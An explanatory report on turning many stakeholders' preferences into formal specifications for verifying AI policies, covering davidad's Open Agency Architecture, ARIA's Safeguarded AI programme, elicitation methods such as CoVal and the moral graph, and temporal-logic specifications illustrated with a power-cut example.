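# Turning many people's preferences into a specification that an AI policy can be checked against

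## What the Open Agency Architecture asks for

The Open Agency Architecture is a proposal for building a very capable AI system without having to take its good behaviour on trust. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who publishes as davidad, introduced it in December 2022 in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. He separates three jobs that a single neural network might otherwise do at once: learning how the world works and what people want from it, planning, and acting in real time. People can then inspect what the system has learned before it plans anything, and software can check the plan before the system acts on it. Davidad cites MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that keeps planning separate from its learned model, as a sign that such a separation need not make a system weaker.

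The Open Agency Architecture has a limited purpose. It would help people through the "acute risk period", roughly the years in which somebody could build an AI that causes a global catastrophe, without causing a catastrophe itself. This requires people who want different things to arrive at a single statement of what they want, in a language exact enough for a mathematical proof.

### Terms, and an example

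Suppose an electricity grid runs short on winter evenings, and an AI system decides who loses power, when, and for how long. It has to divide the cuts between a hospital with backup generators and several thousand households.

A policy is a rule that determines what an AI system does in each situation. Here, it turns readings of supply and demand into orders to switch off particular lines. A world model is a formal description of how the world responds to actions, which software uses to predict a policy's effects. A trajectory is one possible course of events over time, as described by the world model. For example, a district goes dark at six, the hospital's generator starts a minute later, and the district has power again by eight. A specification is a statement in a formal language that each trajectory either satisfies or violates, or satisfies to a measured degree. "The hospital is never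 without power for more than ten minutes" could become a specification once somebody defines "the hospital" and "power".

Verification means proving that a policy meets a specification, relative to a world model, while validation means finding out whether the specification matches what people meant. For example, if the specification counts a hospital as having power when its corridors are lit, a policy can pass verification and still leave the intensive care unit without power.

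The world model that davidad has in mind does not give every event a single probability. It is a set of probability distributions (a "credal set"), so that it can hold a range wherever the evidence does not support one figure. If engineers know only that the generator fails to start between 1 and 5 times in 100, the model keeps the whole range. Write M for the set, π for the policy and φ for the specification. To verify the policy is then to prove that

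min over P in M of P(the trajectory satisfies φ, given π) ≥ 1 − ε

for some small ε. The bound has to hold under the least favourable distribution in the set, so a proof about the hospital has to allow for a generator that fails 5 times in 100. Mathematics does not supply ε. It is a level of risk, and the people who would bear the risk may not agree on it.

### The steps that involve people

davidad divides the architecture into ten components, with the warning that he grows less confident as the detail increases. Five of them deal with people's preferences.

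An agenda-setting system first helps the people's representatives agree on which principles and outcomes are open to negotiation. In the power-cut case, they might have to decide whether compensation payments are negotiable, or whether cuts may fall more heavily on large users. He leaves open how to choose the representatives.

Other AI services meanwhile build the world model from data and human ideas, and people review it much as programmers review each other's code. The model supplies the vocabulary for the next step, elicitation, which is any procedure that gets a person to express preferences in a usable form. AI services called "elicitors" help stakeholders express their desiderata in the model's formal language. Stakeholders are the people or groups whom the policy affects and whose preferences are to count. A desideratum is something a stakeholder wants of a trajectory, such as fewer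 hours without heating, and it can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

Some elicitors do the opposite and look for trajectories that satisfy everything a person has said so far but that the person would still find appalling. A householder who asks for at most four hours of cuts a week might be shown all four hours falling on the coldest night of the year, or 240 cuts of one minute each. Rejecting such a trajectory brings out a condition that the householder had not thought to mention. A search that finds nothing is only limited evidence that the stated conditions are complete, because the service must already predict what people disapprove of, which is much of what elicitation is meant to discover. The search can also find only harms that the world model can represent, so it would miss a freezing flat if the model left out indoor temperatures.

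Version control keeps track of the resulting statements. Programmers use it to record who changed what in shared code, and davidad wants one system for the world model and another for preferences. The preference records depend on the world model, so a change in the model can require updating them, which programmers call "rebasing". If the modellers replace the item "hospital" with twelve wards on separate power lines, a request that the hospital keep its power no longer has a definite meaning, and somebody has to consult the people who made the request.

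Reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by repeated trial against a score, then produces policies that do well under various weightings of the desiderata. A bargaining solver calculates what each policy is worth to each stakeholder and selects one that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for someone and worse for no one. Suppose policy A is worth 9 to the hospital and 3 to the households, policy B is worth 6 to each, and policy C is worth 5 to each. The solver rejects C because both stakeholders do better under B. A and B are both Pareto-optimal, so choosing between them requires a bargaining rule. davidad does not commit to a particular rule, though John Nash's is the usual starting point. He provides for randomisation, using random numbers from a public source that anyone can check.

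The stakeholders still have to approve the outcome. They receive reports on the proposed policy and on what is expected to happen without it, then decide by weighted majority vote, or by another method that a weighted majority prefers. Comparing the two is sensible, because households may well accept a rota they dislike if the alternative is unplanned blackouts. But a majority can approve a policy that a minority regards as disastrous, and davidad does not say how the weights are set. With one hospital and several thousand households, the choice of weights could determine the result.

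### What may be traded and what may not

Desiderata can be traded against each other. For example, a household may give up an hour of supply in return for a day's warning. Safety features, by contrast, are constraints. Each is a number that software can calculate from a trajectory. It is zero when nothing has gone wrong in the respect it measures, and becomes more negative the worse things get. The planner considers only policies that keep every safety feature close to zero, and among these it looks for one that scores well on a weighted combination of the desiderata.

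Under davidad's Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis ("deontic" means relating to duties and prohibitions), there is a set of features, intelligible to people, such that keeping all of them near zero gives reasonable confidence that humanity will very probably survive. It must also be feasible to keep them there, with high probability, using technology within the reach of science. Each feature added to the set rules out some disasters but also some policies, so making the set more protective makes it harder to satisfy. His one allowance is that, during an early period while the system is building infrastructure on a planetary scale, only the difference its own actions make to the features would count.

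The safety features davidad has in mind concern the survival of the species, but the same structure applies to power cuts. Power for intensive care would be a safety feature, and the length of household cuts would be a desideratum. A household where somebody depends on a ventilator is harder to classify. People can also disagree about the sorting itself, because needs are exempt from bargaining and every stakeholder therefore has a motive to present a wish as a need. davidad's own examples already mix the two. Alongside limits on the worst harms, he would guarantee a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living.

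He still expects the list to be short. He sees a vast middle ground between everything that an ideal human ethics would endorse and the bare demand that an AI not kill everyone, and he thinks some fairly natural property of trajectories within it should be enough. His optimism rests largely on work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, who were trying to define mathematically the boundaries between a living thing or a group and its surroundings. He can accept such a limited specification because he regards the system as a stopgap. Its founders would put a time limit on the top-level policy, perhaps some decades, to avoid fixing one generation's choices for good. He concedes that people will eventually need a far more ambitious way for machines to learn or discover values. He would rather have AI that people could trust as a virtuous agent, but he fears that nobody will manage it before much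 more powerful systems arrive.

The same view explains davidad's preference for dialogue. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers people's goals from their behavior. A cooperative version treats person and machine as partners in a game in which only the person knows the goal. davidad proposes to rely mainly on conversation instead, tied to a representation of preferences that people can read in full. The crux, he says, is his belief that success at the present stage does not require loading very much of human values into the machine. Conversation captures only what people can put into words, which is a serious limitation if the machine needs most of what they care about but a tolerable one if it needs only a few firm limits. But people can read the result and correct it.

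This argument applies better to the safety features than to the desiderata. A short list of limits may keep humanity alive, but the bargaining solver also needs detailed preferences about ordinary things, such as how many cold evenings in one district are worth an hour of surgery. For those preferences, it is not obvious that a little information is enough.

### The argument in four premises

Laid out as an argument, the plan rests on these premises:

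1. An AI service can elicit each person's preferences in the terms of the world model.
2. People and software can write those preferences as a formal specification without losing what matters.
3. Some procedure can combine many people's specifications into one that they find acceptable.
4. Software can verify a policy against the combined specification.

If all four hold and the world model is accurate enough, the policy will very probably deliver what people agreed to. The rest of this report covers how to elicit preferences, write them formally and combine them, and assumes that verification works.

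Besides Deontic Sufficiency, davidad lists three hypotheses in 2022: that people can build and understand a good enough world model, that checking trained policies against it will become feasible, and that time limits can prevent lock-in. He does not list the hypothesis that many people's preferences will combine acceptably. He adds that if any hypothesis fails, the failure will be detectable before deployment, so the attempt will be a flop rather than a catastrophe. That is plausible for verification, where a missing proof is obvious. But a policy can pass every proof against a specification that leaves out something important, and only the adversarial elicitors and the stakeholders' review could catch the omission before deployment.

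### From a forum post to a public programme

davidad took his ideas to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. In March 2024 he added a note to the 2022 text saying that his thesis for an ARIA programme, Safeguarded AI, had largely overtaken it, though he still considered the programme an open agency architecture. A roadmap of May 2023 had by then taken up the design of a prototype, including a method of elicitation. The programme has £59 million behind it and is due to end in late 2027.

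In October 2024, ARIA issued a separate call for proposals on the part that concerns people. *Safeguarded AI* (2024) offered £3.4 million, about 6 per cent of the programme's budget, to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. Its list of open problems included ways for representative groups to deliberate about specifications and acceptable risks, and bargaining methods for when stakeholders' goals are irreconcilable. One suggestion was to aggregate "reach-avoid" specifications, which name states to reach and states to avoid, into a single score for whole trajectories.

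ARIA funded six teams, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page for the strand. Two work directly on this report's subject. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick works on aggregating safety preferences with social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on deliberative specifications for AI. Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute are trying to build a field around better formal models of society. The other teams work on AI that follows the law, the governance of AI research organisations, and verification that protects privacy.

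The programme then changed course. In a November 2025 interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, which made a dedicated team to develop machine learning for the programme much less valuable. ARIA stopped selecting a team shortly before applications closed. According to its *Safeguarded AI* overview page, it also dropped a planned second call for applications in cyber-physical systems, meaning software that controls physical processes, and turned to cybersecurity. This may be a loss for the study of preferences, because users of a power grid want conflicting things from it, while users of a verified firewall mostly want the same thing.

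The problem remained a concern of the programme after Nora Ammann succeeded davidad as director and he became technical advisor. In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann lists preference elicitation and aggregation first among the leading concerns of the sociotechnical strand. She asks for bargaining methods that still work when information about people's preferences and attitudes to risk is partial or uncertain. She judges success by whether specifications reflect "something defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". She also argues that the matter becomes more pressing as AI improves, because once machines do the proving, trust depends on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit. Researchers at an international AI safety meeting organised by Singapore that same month also included specification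 for many stakeholders among their priorities. They thought disagreement about how AI should behave was impossible to eliminate, but saw room for principled ways of balancing the different views.

New funding has gone elsewhere since then. ARIA's *Funded projects* page still listed the sociotechnical strand in September 2026, but on 3 December the only open call on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page was for cybersecurity. In 2024, ARIA had expected to open a second sociotechnical call, worth £1 million, around late 2026. That call may be late, although in May Ammann had already described the tooling side of the programme, which includes the strand, as fully funded. The call was meant to fund evaluations of how Safeguarded AI systems affect society, not new methods of eliciting or combining preferences.

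## What a person's preferences are and how to elicit them

### Preferences, values, norms and limits

A preference over trajectories ranks possible courses of events, where x ≽ y means that a person considers trajectory x at least as good as trajectory y. The relation is a preorder if every trajectory is at least as good as itself and x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. A person is indifferent between x and y if both x ≽ y and y ≽ x hold. If neither holds, the two are incomparable for that person. A small improvement to one option breaks indifference but may not make incomparable options comparable. For example, a householder who is indifferent between a power cut on Monday and one on Tuesday will choose Tuesday if it comes with a pound off the bill. Someone who cannot compare ten minutes without power on a hospital ward with a night without heating across a district may still be unable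 to compare them if the night's outage is five minutes shorter.

Many methods in AI replace the ranking with a number for each trajectory, its utility, which makes every pair comparable. Often they also treat utility as a sum of rewards, one for each moment:

U(trajectory) = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

where s is the state of the world and a the action taken. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, point out that such a sum cannot easily express preferences about how events hang together over time, such as a wish that somebody keep a promise. If each dark hour costs one point, four hours in a row and four separate hours both cost four points, though only the first may thaw a freezer. The sum can separate them only if the description of each moment includes how long the power has been off.

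A value is one kind of reason for a preference. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend wants it to be open and to allow an intimate conversation, but only the intimacy is a value. A norm is a standard of conduct to which people hold each other. A norm that a grid operator gives a day's notice of a power cut binds the operator even on a day when nobody would mind going without it.

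A hard limit is a condition that its holder will not trade for anything else on offer, such as the hospital's maximum of ten minutes without power. A preorder can represent a hard limit by ranking every trajectory that breaks it below every trajectory that keeps it, which a weighted sum cannot always do.

### Weighting features

The 2023 roadmap for a prototype proposed a direct method. The system asks which features of a decision a person cares about and suggests a measure for each. For fairness, it might suggest the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. If the person wants a particular option to win, a simple threshold is enough. The person then sees a varied set of feasible outcomes, including the best one for each feature, arranged on a line from worst to best. Each of the n features starts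 with a weight of 1/n. The person changes the weights with sliders that keep their sum at 1, and the outcomes immediately move along the line.

Software can calculate such a score for any outcome whose features it can measure, and can check a policy against a minimum score once somebody sets one. Mistakes are more likely to come from the measures than from the calculation. A rota that cuts every home off for ten hours has the same perfect Gini coefficient as one that cuts every home off for one hour, and the coefficient doesn't reflect whether one of the homes has a newborn baby. Counting savings in pence instead of pounds also multiplies their influence on the score by a hundred unless somebody rescales them. The simplest version of the method has no world model, so people rate decisions rather than their predicted outcomes. A householder would judge "line 7 off from six to eight" without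 a forecast of the indoor temperature.

Suppose now that the hospital will not accept cheaper electricity in return for any cut longer than ten minutes. Let s be the saving, let L be 1 if a long cut happens and 0 otherwise, and let w be the weight on avoiding long cuts:

score = (1 − w)s − wL

A long cut lowers the score by w. If B is the largest possible saving, a saving can raise the score by at most (1 − w)B, so the score is consistent with the hospital's refusal whenever w > B/(1 + B). If B = 1, w must be above 0.5, and if B = 99 in the same units, w must be above 0.99. If savings have no upper bound, then for any w below 1, a large enough saving makes the score favour the long cut. Setting w = 1 preserves the refusal, but price then has no effect on the score, even when the hospital is choosing between two rotas that both avoid long cuts.

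Even with a bounded saving, the result depends on L jumping from 0 to 1 at the ten-minute mark. If the feature were the number of minutes beyond ten, a cut one second too long would barely lower the score, and a tiny saving would offset it. Uncertainty is also a problem, because with w = 0.6 and B = 1, a 10 per cent chance of a long cut lowers the expected score by 0.06, which any saving above 0.15 outweighs. The hospital may well tolerate some risk, since no grid is free of it, but it never agreed to trade risk for savings at this rate.

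It is cleaner to represent a person's refusal to trade off a value separately from the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two ways of doing this: giving some values strict priority over others, or keeping some within a fixed range while maximising the rest. davidad's safety features use the second method. An elicitor then has to find out whether "very important" means a large weight or a limit, which people can't indicate with a slider.

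### Learning from comparisons

A person can choose between two complete outcomes instead of weighing features in the abstract. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method of training chatbots, usually fits a numerical score to such choices. It assumes that people pick the higher-scoring option more often as the difference in score grows, which allows for occasional mistakes. But a single score ranks every pair of outcomes, including pairs that the person cannot compare.

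Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, keep the incomparable pairs. Their preference automaton is a variant of the finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of states that moves between states as events occur. An ordinary finite automaton accepts or rejects each sequence of events. In a preference automaton, each state has a rank, and the ranks are only partially ordered. To compare two trajectories, software runs both through the automaton and compares the ranks of their final states.

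Their example is a bee robot that has to pollinate a garden on a limited battery. It cannot work in the rain, and when it meets a bird it must wait until the bird leaves. Its supervisor distinguishes four goals:

- p₁: pollinate the tulips first, then at least one other type of flower
- p₂: pollinate two types, starting with daisies or orchids
- p₃: pollinate only tulips
- p₄: pollinate nothing, or only daisies, or only orchids

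The supervisor likes p₁ best and p₄ least, and cannot compare p₂ with p₃. Tulips followed by daisies achieve p₁, but the reverse order achieves only p₂, so a fixed number of points per flower could not reproduce this ranking. A ranking of this kind could also distinguish a power cut that follows a warning from one that precedes it.

Because the automaton is already a formal object, software could check, for example, that a policy achieves p₁ or p₂ with a probability of at least 95 per cent. If the person's goals are known in advance, engineers can also build an automaton from formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. Rahmani and Fu address the harder case, in which the program must learn both the goals and their ranking.

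The person compares pairs of event sequences and says whether one is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. The algorithm groups the sequences that the person judged equally good, orders the groups, and builds a tree with one state for every beginning of a sequence. It then tries to merge states, rejecting any merger that would give one state two different ranks. In a small worked example, this reduces 15 states to four. Merging also lets the resulting automaton rank sequences that the person never saw.

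Rahmani and Fu prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether some automaton with at most k states fits a given set of answers. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can efficiently find the smallest automaton for every set of answers. Their algorithm is efficient, but it is guaranteed to recover the smallest automaton equivalent to the person's true one only from what they call a characteristic sample. The sequences in such a sample must reach every state of the true automaton and use every transition. The answers must distinguish any two states that differ, and must determine, directly or by transitivity, every preference and every indifference among the sampled sequences.

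These conditions refer to the automaton that the answers are supposed to reveal, so an elicitor cannot easily tell when it has asked enough questions. Asking about every pair of sequences is impractical. Three kinds of event give 1,093 sequences of up to six steps and almost 600,000 pairs, although transitivity makes many of the questions unnecessary. The guarantee also assumes that every answer is correct, but a tired householder will contradict herself. The setting has a single user, and the method does not specify what to do when the hospital and the households produce different automata.

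Another weakness of comparisons is that they can only reveal preferences about things on which the options differ. A household that sees only rotas with a day's warning can't show how much the warning matters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports a study of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied substantially more than the answers of 21 language models. Choices among such similar answers were not enough to learn how people differed, even on two of the main dimensions along which values vary across the world. The paper proposes generating candidates that are deliberately unlike each other.

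### Dialogue and deliberation

People can express far more in ordinary language, which davidad prefers, than with sliders or comparisons. The largest language-based effort discussed here is OpenAI's *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). *CoVal* recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and showed each of them up to 20 invented requests to a chatbot on contested subjects. For each request, participants ranked four possible answers. They then rated six ready-made criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"), and could add criteria of their own. After cleaning, the dataset had 986 requests and around 15,000 criteria.

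CoVal has two versions. CoVal-full keeps all the usable criteria, an average of 15.4 per request, including those that conflict. For a request about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary and another wanted the Islamic context. CoVal-core has up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per request, which a language model helped to select and reword under human review. CoVal-core is easier to use, but selecting compatible criteria can remove the disagreement between participants. When a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without being sued, CoVal-full includes criteria favouring a clear moral objection and others favouring a neutral, non-judgmental tone, but CoVal-core includes neither.

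To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, rank a fresh set of three answers to each of 140 requests: the crowd's original favourite, a rewrite guided by the criteria, and a rewrite for general helpfulness and clarity. Individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The scores ordered about three quarters of the pairs the same way as the crowd's average ranking. The criteria are therefore informative about what the group wants but a weak guide to any one person's preferences. CoVal-core did as well as CoVal-full, so the discarded criteria added little to predictions on these answers, though they may have mattered to the people who wrote them.

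The moral graph, from the Meaning Alignment Institute, is a method for finding the values behind such judgments. Klingefjord and colleagues had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, about how a chatbot should respond in one of three situations, such as a Christian girl considering an abortion. When a participant offered a slogan, GPT-4 asked what good thing the slogan protected, or when the participant had lived by it and what they had paid attention to then. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to attend to when choosing. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97 per cent of participants arrived at a card.

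Participants next read short stories, also written by GPT-4, in which a fictional person moves from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser. Here, value A is wiser than value B in a context if a person who has learned to choose by A no longer needs B, because A clarifies what mattered about B or balances it with something else. If a majority agreed, an arrow was added to the graph from the less wise value to the wiser one, for a total of 100 arrows among 85 values. PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, then finds the leading values by passing support along the arrows.

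Most participants (89 per cent) thought that their value had ended up in a fair place, even if others had judged another value wiser. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) cites this result in presenting the moral graph as an alternative to treating values as competing preferences. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so votes may partly reflect its skill at persuasion, as Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that participants chose cards from other situations as often as cards from their own, 38 per cent of the time in both cases. They read this as a sign that the values generalise, though very general cards would produce the same pattern.

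Power cuts would be a difficult case for the moral graph. Klingefjord and colleagues expect some questions to be power struggles in which one side gains what the other loses, and expect these to appear as cycles, where each value is judged wiser than the next and the last wiser than the first. For such cases they suggest voting or separate, personalised models. A power shortage is close to this situation, because an hour of supply for one district is an hour less for another, and the districts cannot each have their own grid.

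Deliberation aimed directly at formal specifications has produced less so far. The AI & Democracy Foundation, one of the teams ARIA funded, says on its web page *Adoption* that it designs and coordinates deliberative processes "for defining formal safety specifications for advanced AI systems". It does not appear to have published a procedure or a specification from the project yet. In a related project, the Foundation is exploring whether something like case law could better connect public deliberation to AI systems.

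CoVal consists of English sentences with ratings attached. The moral graph has a formal structure, but its values are also English text, so software can follow its arrows but can't decide whether a particular trajectory honours a value. Both projects also concern a chatbot's answers, which a person can read in full, whereas only a world model can predict the consequences of a grid policy. Suppose a values card directs attention to "residents who cannot keep themselves warm". Before a machine could check a policy against it, somebody would have to define which residents count, choose an indoor temperature, set how long a home may fall below it, and fix the required probability. The people who approved the card would then have to approve those choices too. *The Missing Layer* (2026) describes this as a general gap in AI safety: translating human intent into something a machine can check has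 not yet matured into an engineering discipline.

### Whether preferences are basic

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences out of reasons and values, whereas sliders and comparisons assume that people already have preferences and only need to report them. A preference recorded without the reason for it is a poor guide when the options change. Suppose a householder prefers a cut on Tuesday to one on Wednesday because her elderly mother visits on Wednesdays. If the visit moves to Tuesday, the recorded preference is wrong, even though she still cares about the same things.

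Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose to model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs those standards against each other as far as possible, and then decides. The weighing can fail, leaving the person's preferences incomplete. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They also cite experiments that found incomplete preferences in people. Such preferences are a strong objection to weighted sums and single scores. The objection has less force against the preference automaton, and in fact they recommend studying temporal logic and partial orders as alternatives, though a partial order also leaves out the reasons for a person's preferences.

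They also argue that an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, which the people concerned negotiate, rather than aim to satisfy everyone's combined preferences. For power cuts, people would try to agree on what a good grid operator does. This resembles davidad's plan in that stakeholders negotiate, but they negotiate over something different.

davidad could concede much of this and reply that his short list of safety limits needs less than a full account of what people value. A nurse and an insurer can support the same ten-minute limit for quite different reasons, and neither has to explain them to the machine. A limit can also hold up better than a preference when circumstances change. A rule that no occupied home may fall below 16 degrees protects the householder's mother on whichever day she visits, without any record that she exists.

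The reply is weaker for numerical choices. Somebody has to choose 16 degrees over 14 and decide how small a chance of breaking the limit is acceptable. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list framing effects and the misjudgment of very high and very low probabilities as ways people depart from rational choice. A tolerable risk of disaster is a very low probability, so people may misjudge it, and they may give one figure when asked about deaths and another when asked about survivors. The kind of deliberation ARIA's 2024 call requested might make their answers more consistent. CoVal and the moral graph provide no evidence on this, because neither project asked participants for such a figure.

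## Writing a specification and knowing that it is right

### What a proof establishes

Once the hospital and the households have stated their limits and agreed on figures, somebody has to write them as formulas that software can check. The check succeeds if, under every model in the accepted set, the policy satisfies the formula with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the risk people have agreed to take. A formula can also be comparative. Ammann gives the example of limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the system did nothing, which would suit a grid that storms can black out anyway.

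Suppose ε is 0.01 and the hospital has one generator, which fails to start between 1 and 5 times in 100. A policy that cuts the hospital's mains supply once meets the standard under the most favourable model, where power returns with probability 0.99, but not under the least favourable, where the probability is 0.95. A second generator of the same kind raises the worst case to 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, provided that the two fail independently in every model. If dirty fuel can stop both at once in some model, the worst case can drop back to 0.95. The formula also covers the whole winter, so the number of cuts matters. With twenty cuts and independent failures, the worst-case chance that power returns every time is 0.9975²⁰, or about 0.95, so the policy fails the check.

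All of this is verification, and the arithmetic would be the same whatever the hospital had meant by "power". If the formula is wrong, reducing ε to one in a million only makes it more certain that the policy will do the wrong thing. Validation has no comparable procedure. Lahiri (2026) points out in *Intent Formalization*, a survey of specifications for AI-written programs, that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

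### The hospital's ten minutes

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has four main operators: G ("always"), F ("at least once, now or later"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). Signal temporal logic (STL) adds numerical quantities and time limits, so that F[0,10] can mean "at some moment in the next ten minutes". "The hospital's power returns within ten minutes" then becomes:

G(cut → F[0,10] power)

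Here "cut" is true at the moment when the operator switches off the hospital's mains supply, and "power" is true whenever the hospital has electricity from any source. In words: always, if a cut begins, then power is on at some moment in the next ten minutes. A generator that starts, runs for one second and dies satisfies the formula. To exclude the flicker, the author can require power to return within ten minutes and then stay on for thirty:

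G(cut → F[0,10] G[0,30] power)

The repaired formula still allows the hospital to lose power after those thirty minutes and stay without it all night. Redefining "cut" as any loss of power prevents this, but a policy could then alternate ten minutes without power and thirty minutes with it, which would leave the hospital without power for a quarter of the winter. The formula also doesn't distinguish an operating theatre from a corridor, since it has only one variable for the hospital's power.

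The order of the operators matters as much as their choice. If the author swaps the last two and writes G[0,30] F[0,10] power, the formula requires that, from every moment in the next half hour, power is on at some point within the following ten minutes. A one-second flicker every ten minutes would satisfy it.

### Whether people can read the formulas

Mistakes of this kind are common even among specialists. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) began the research for *Little Tricky Logic* after a roboticist made an error while introducing LTL at a research talk and nobody in the audience noticed. They surveyed about 160 students from three successive logic classes and 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods. Participants translated formulas into English and English into formulas, and judged whether particular sequences of events satisfied a formula. Students and researchers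 made similar errors, most often when turning English into LTL, which is what writing a specification requires. Some people left out an "always" or added one by accident. Without the outer "always", the hospital's formula would apply only to the first moment of the winter.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested validation directly by asking 62 people, 13 of them familiar with formal methods, to judge formulas for a game of capture the flag on a grid. To win, the blue team had to bring a flag home without running into the stationary red players. In each of 30 cases, participants saw the starting position and a formula, and decided whether every plan that satisfied the formula would win, no plan could satisfy it, or some plan could satisfy it and still lose. They were right 45 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, compared with the 33 per cent expected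 from random guessing.

Neither the complexity of a formula nor its presentation (as symbols, indented English or a decision tree) had a significant effect. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. Participants tended to approve formulas, so they were usually right about valid ones and usually wrong about ones that allowed blue to lose. They were almost as confident when wrong as when right. For a hospital, wrongly approving a formula is the more dangerous error, because the bad formula goes on to the prover, whereas rejecting a good one only wastes some time.

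The 45 per cent may be higher or lower than the success rate of a real review. Hospital engineers know their building far better than the participants knew the game, and they could take weeks over one formula. On the other hand, the rules of the game settled what counted as winning, so software could have worked out the right answer to every question. A real specification comes with no such answers. The result does refute the common assumption that formulas are self-explanatory. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers that claimed temporal logic makes systems interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

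Training has not removed the difficulty. In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, a standard teaching method in which people work through problems instead of only reading about them, but system validation was still difficult.

### Translation by machine

Language models can take over writing the specification, and Lahiri reports some success with ordinary software. Models wrote conditions that a program's output had to meet, and these caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects, including some that an established tool had missed. Another system turned the prose standards for 20 network formats into formal specifications, from which a compiler produced provably correct code. This work dates from 2024 and 2025, so current models would probably do better.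 Translating requirements into temporal logic may be harder. In *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic*, Melani, Bartocci and Chiari (2025) still considered close human supervision necessary when models do this.

Better models will not remove the ambiguity of the original request. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. The user may want to keep one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or to remove every number that repeats, which gives 1, 3, 4. A stronger model can formalise either reading more reliably, but it still needs information about which one the user meant.

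Expert review does not always catch the problem either. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but an empty result satisfies it whatever the lists contain. The hospital's first formula had the same fault, since it excluded some bad outcomes but allowed an absurd one.

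An automated test found this fault by measuring soundness and completeness. A specification is sound if it accepts every example known to be good, and its completeness is the share of deliberately spoiled examples that it rejects. The same test would work on the hospital's formulas. In one good trajectory, power returns after four minutes and stays on. In three spoiled versions, power returns after fourteen minutes, returns for one second and then fails for the night, or returns only in the corridors. The original formula rejects one spoiled version and the repaired formula rejects two. Neither can reject the corridor case, because a world model with a single variable for the hospital's power cannot represent it.

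A system called TiCoder has a language model write several candidate programs, searches for inputs on which they behave differently, and asks the user which behaviour is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40 to 84 per cent. For the hospital, a model could write both versions of the formula, and software could look for a trajectory that satisfies only one of them, such as the flicker. A hospital manager could then reject the flicker without reading either formula.

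This is close to what davidad wants from his adversarial elicitors, and it is the best evidence so far that people can use examples to validate specifications they cannot validate by reading. But the study was small and used short benchmark problems. The method also works only if the candidates disagree. If they all treat the hospital as a single load, no question about the operating theatre will come up.

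### Rules that experts wrote and solvers searched

The closest working example to davidad's plan is a family of projects on SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules. Lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users write the rules together in a formal language that resembles English. Each rule requires the system to respond to an event within a set time, unless an exception applies. A solver, a program that works out whether any course of events can satisfy a set of formulas, then searches the rules for faults.

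*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes rules for a robot that assists people at home. When a smoke alarm sounds, the robot must call emergency support within two minutes. When it finds a person on the floor, it must call within four minutes if the person assents, and must not call during that time otherwise. One analysis found that these rules conflict if a fallen person refuses help and the smoke alarm then sounds, because the first rule requires a call that the second forbids. Another found that the rule about falls was too restrictive, because an unconscious person cannot assent.

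Calinescu and colleagues repaired both faults by limiting the ban to people who respond when spoken to and shortening it to one minute. The rules are now consistent, but a refusal binds the robot for only a minute, after which nothing in the rules prevents it from calling anyway. Ethicists would have to judge whether this respects the person's autonomy, because a solver would not flag it.

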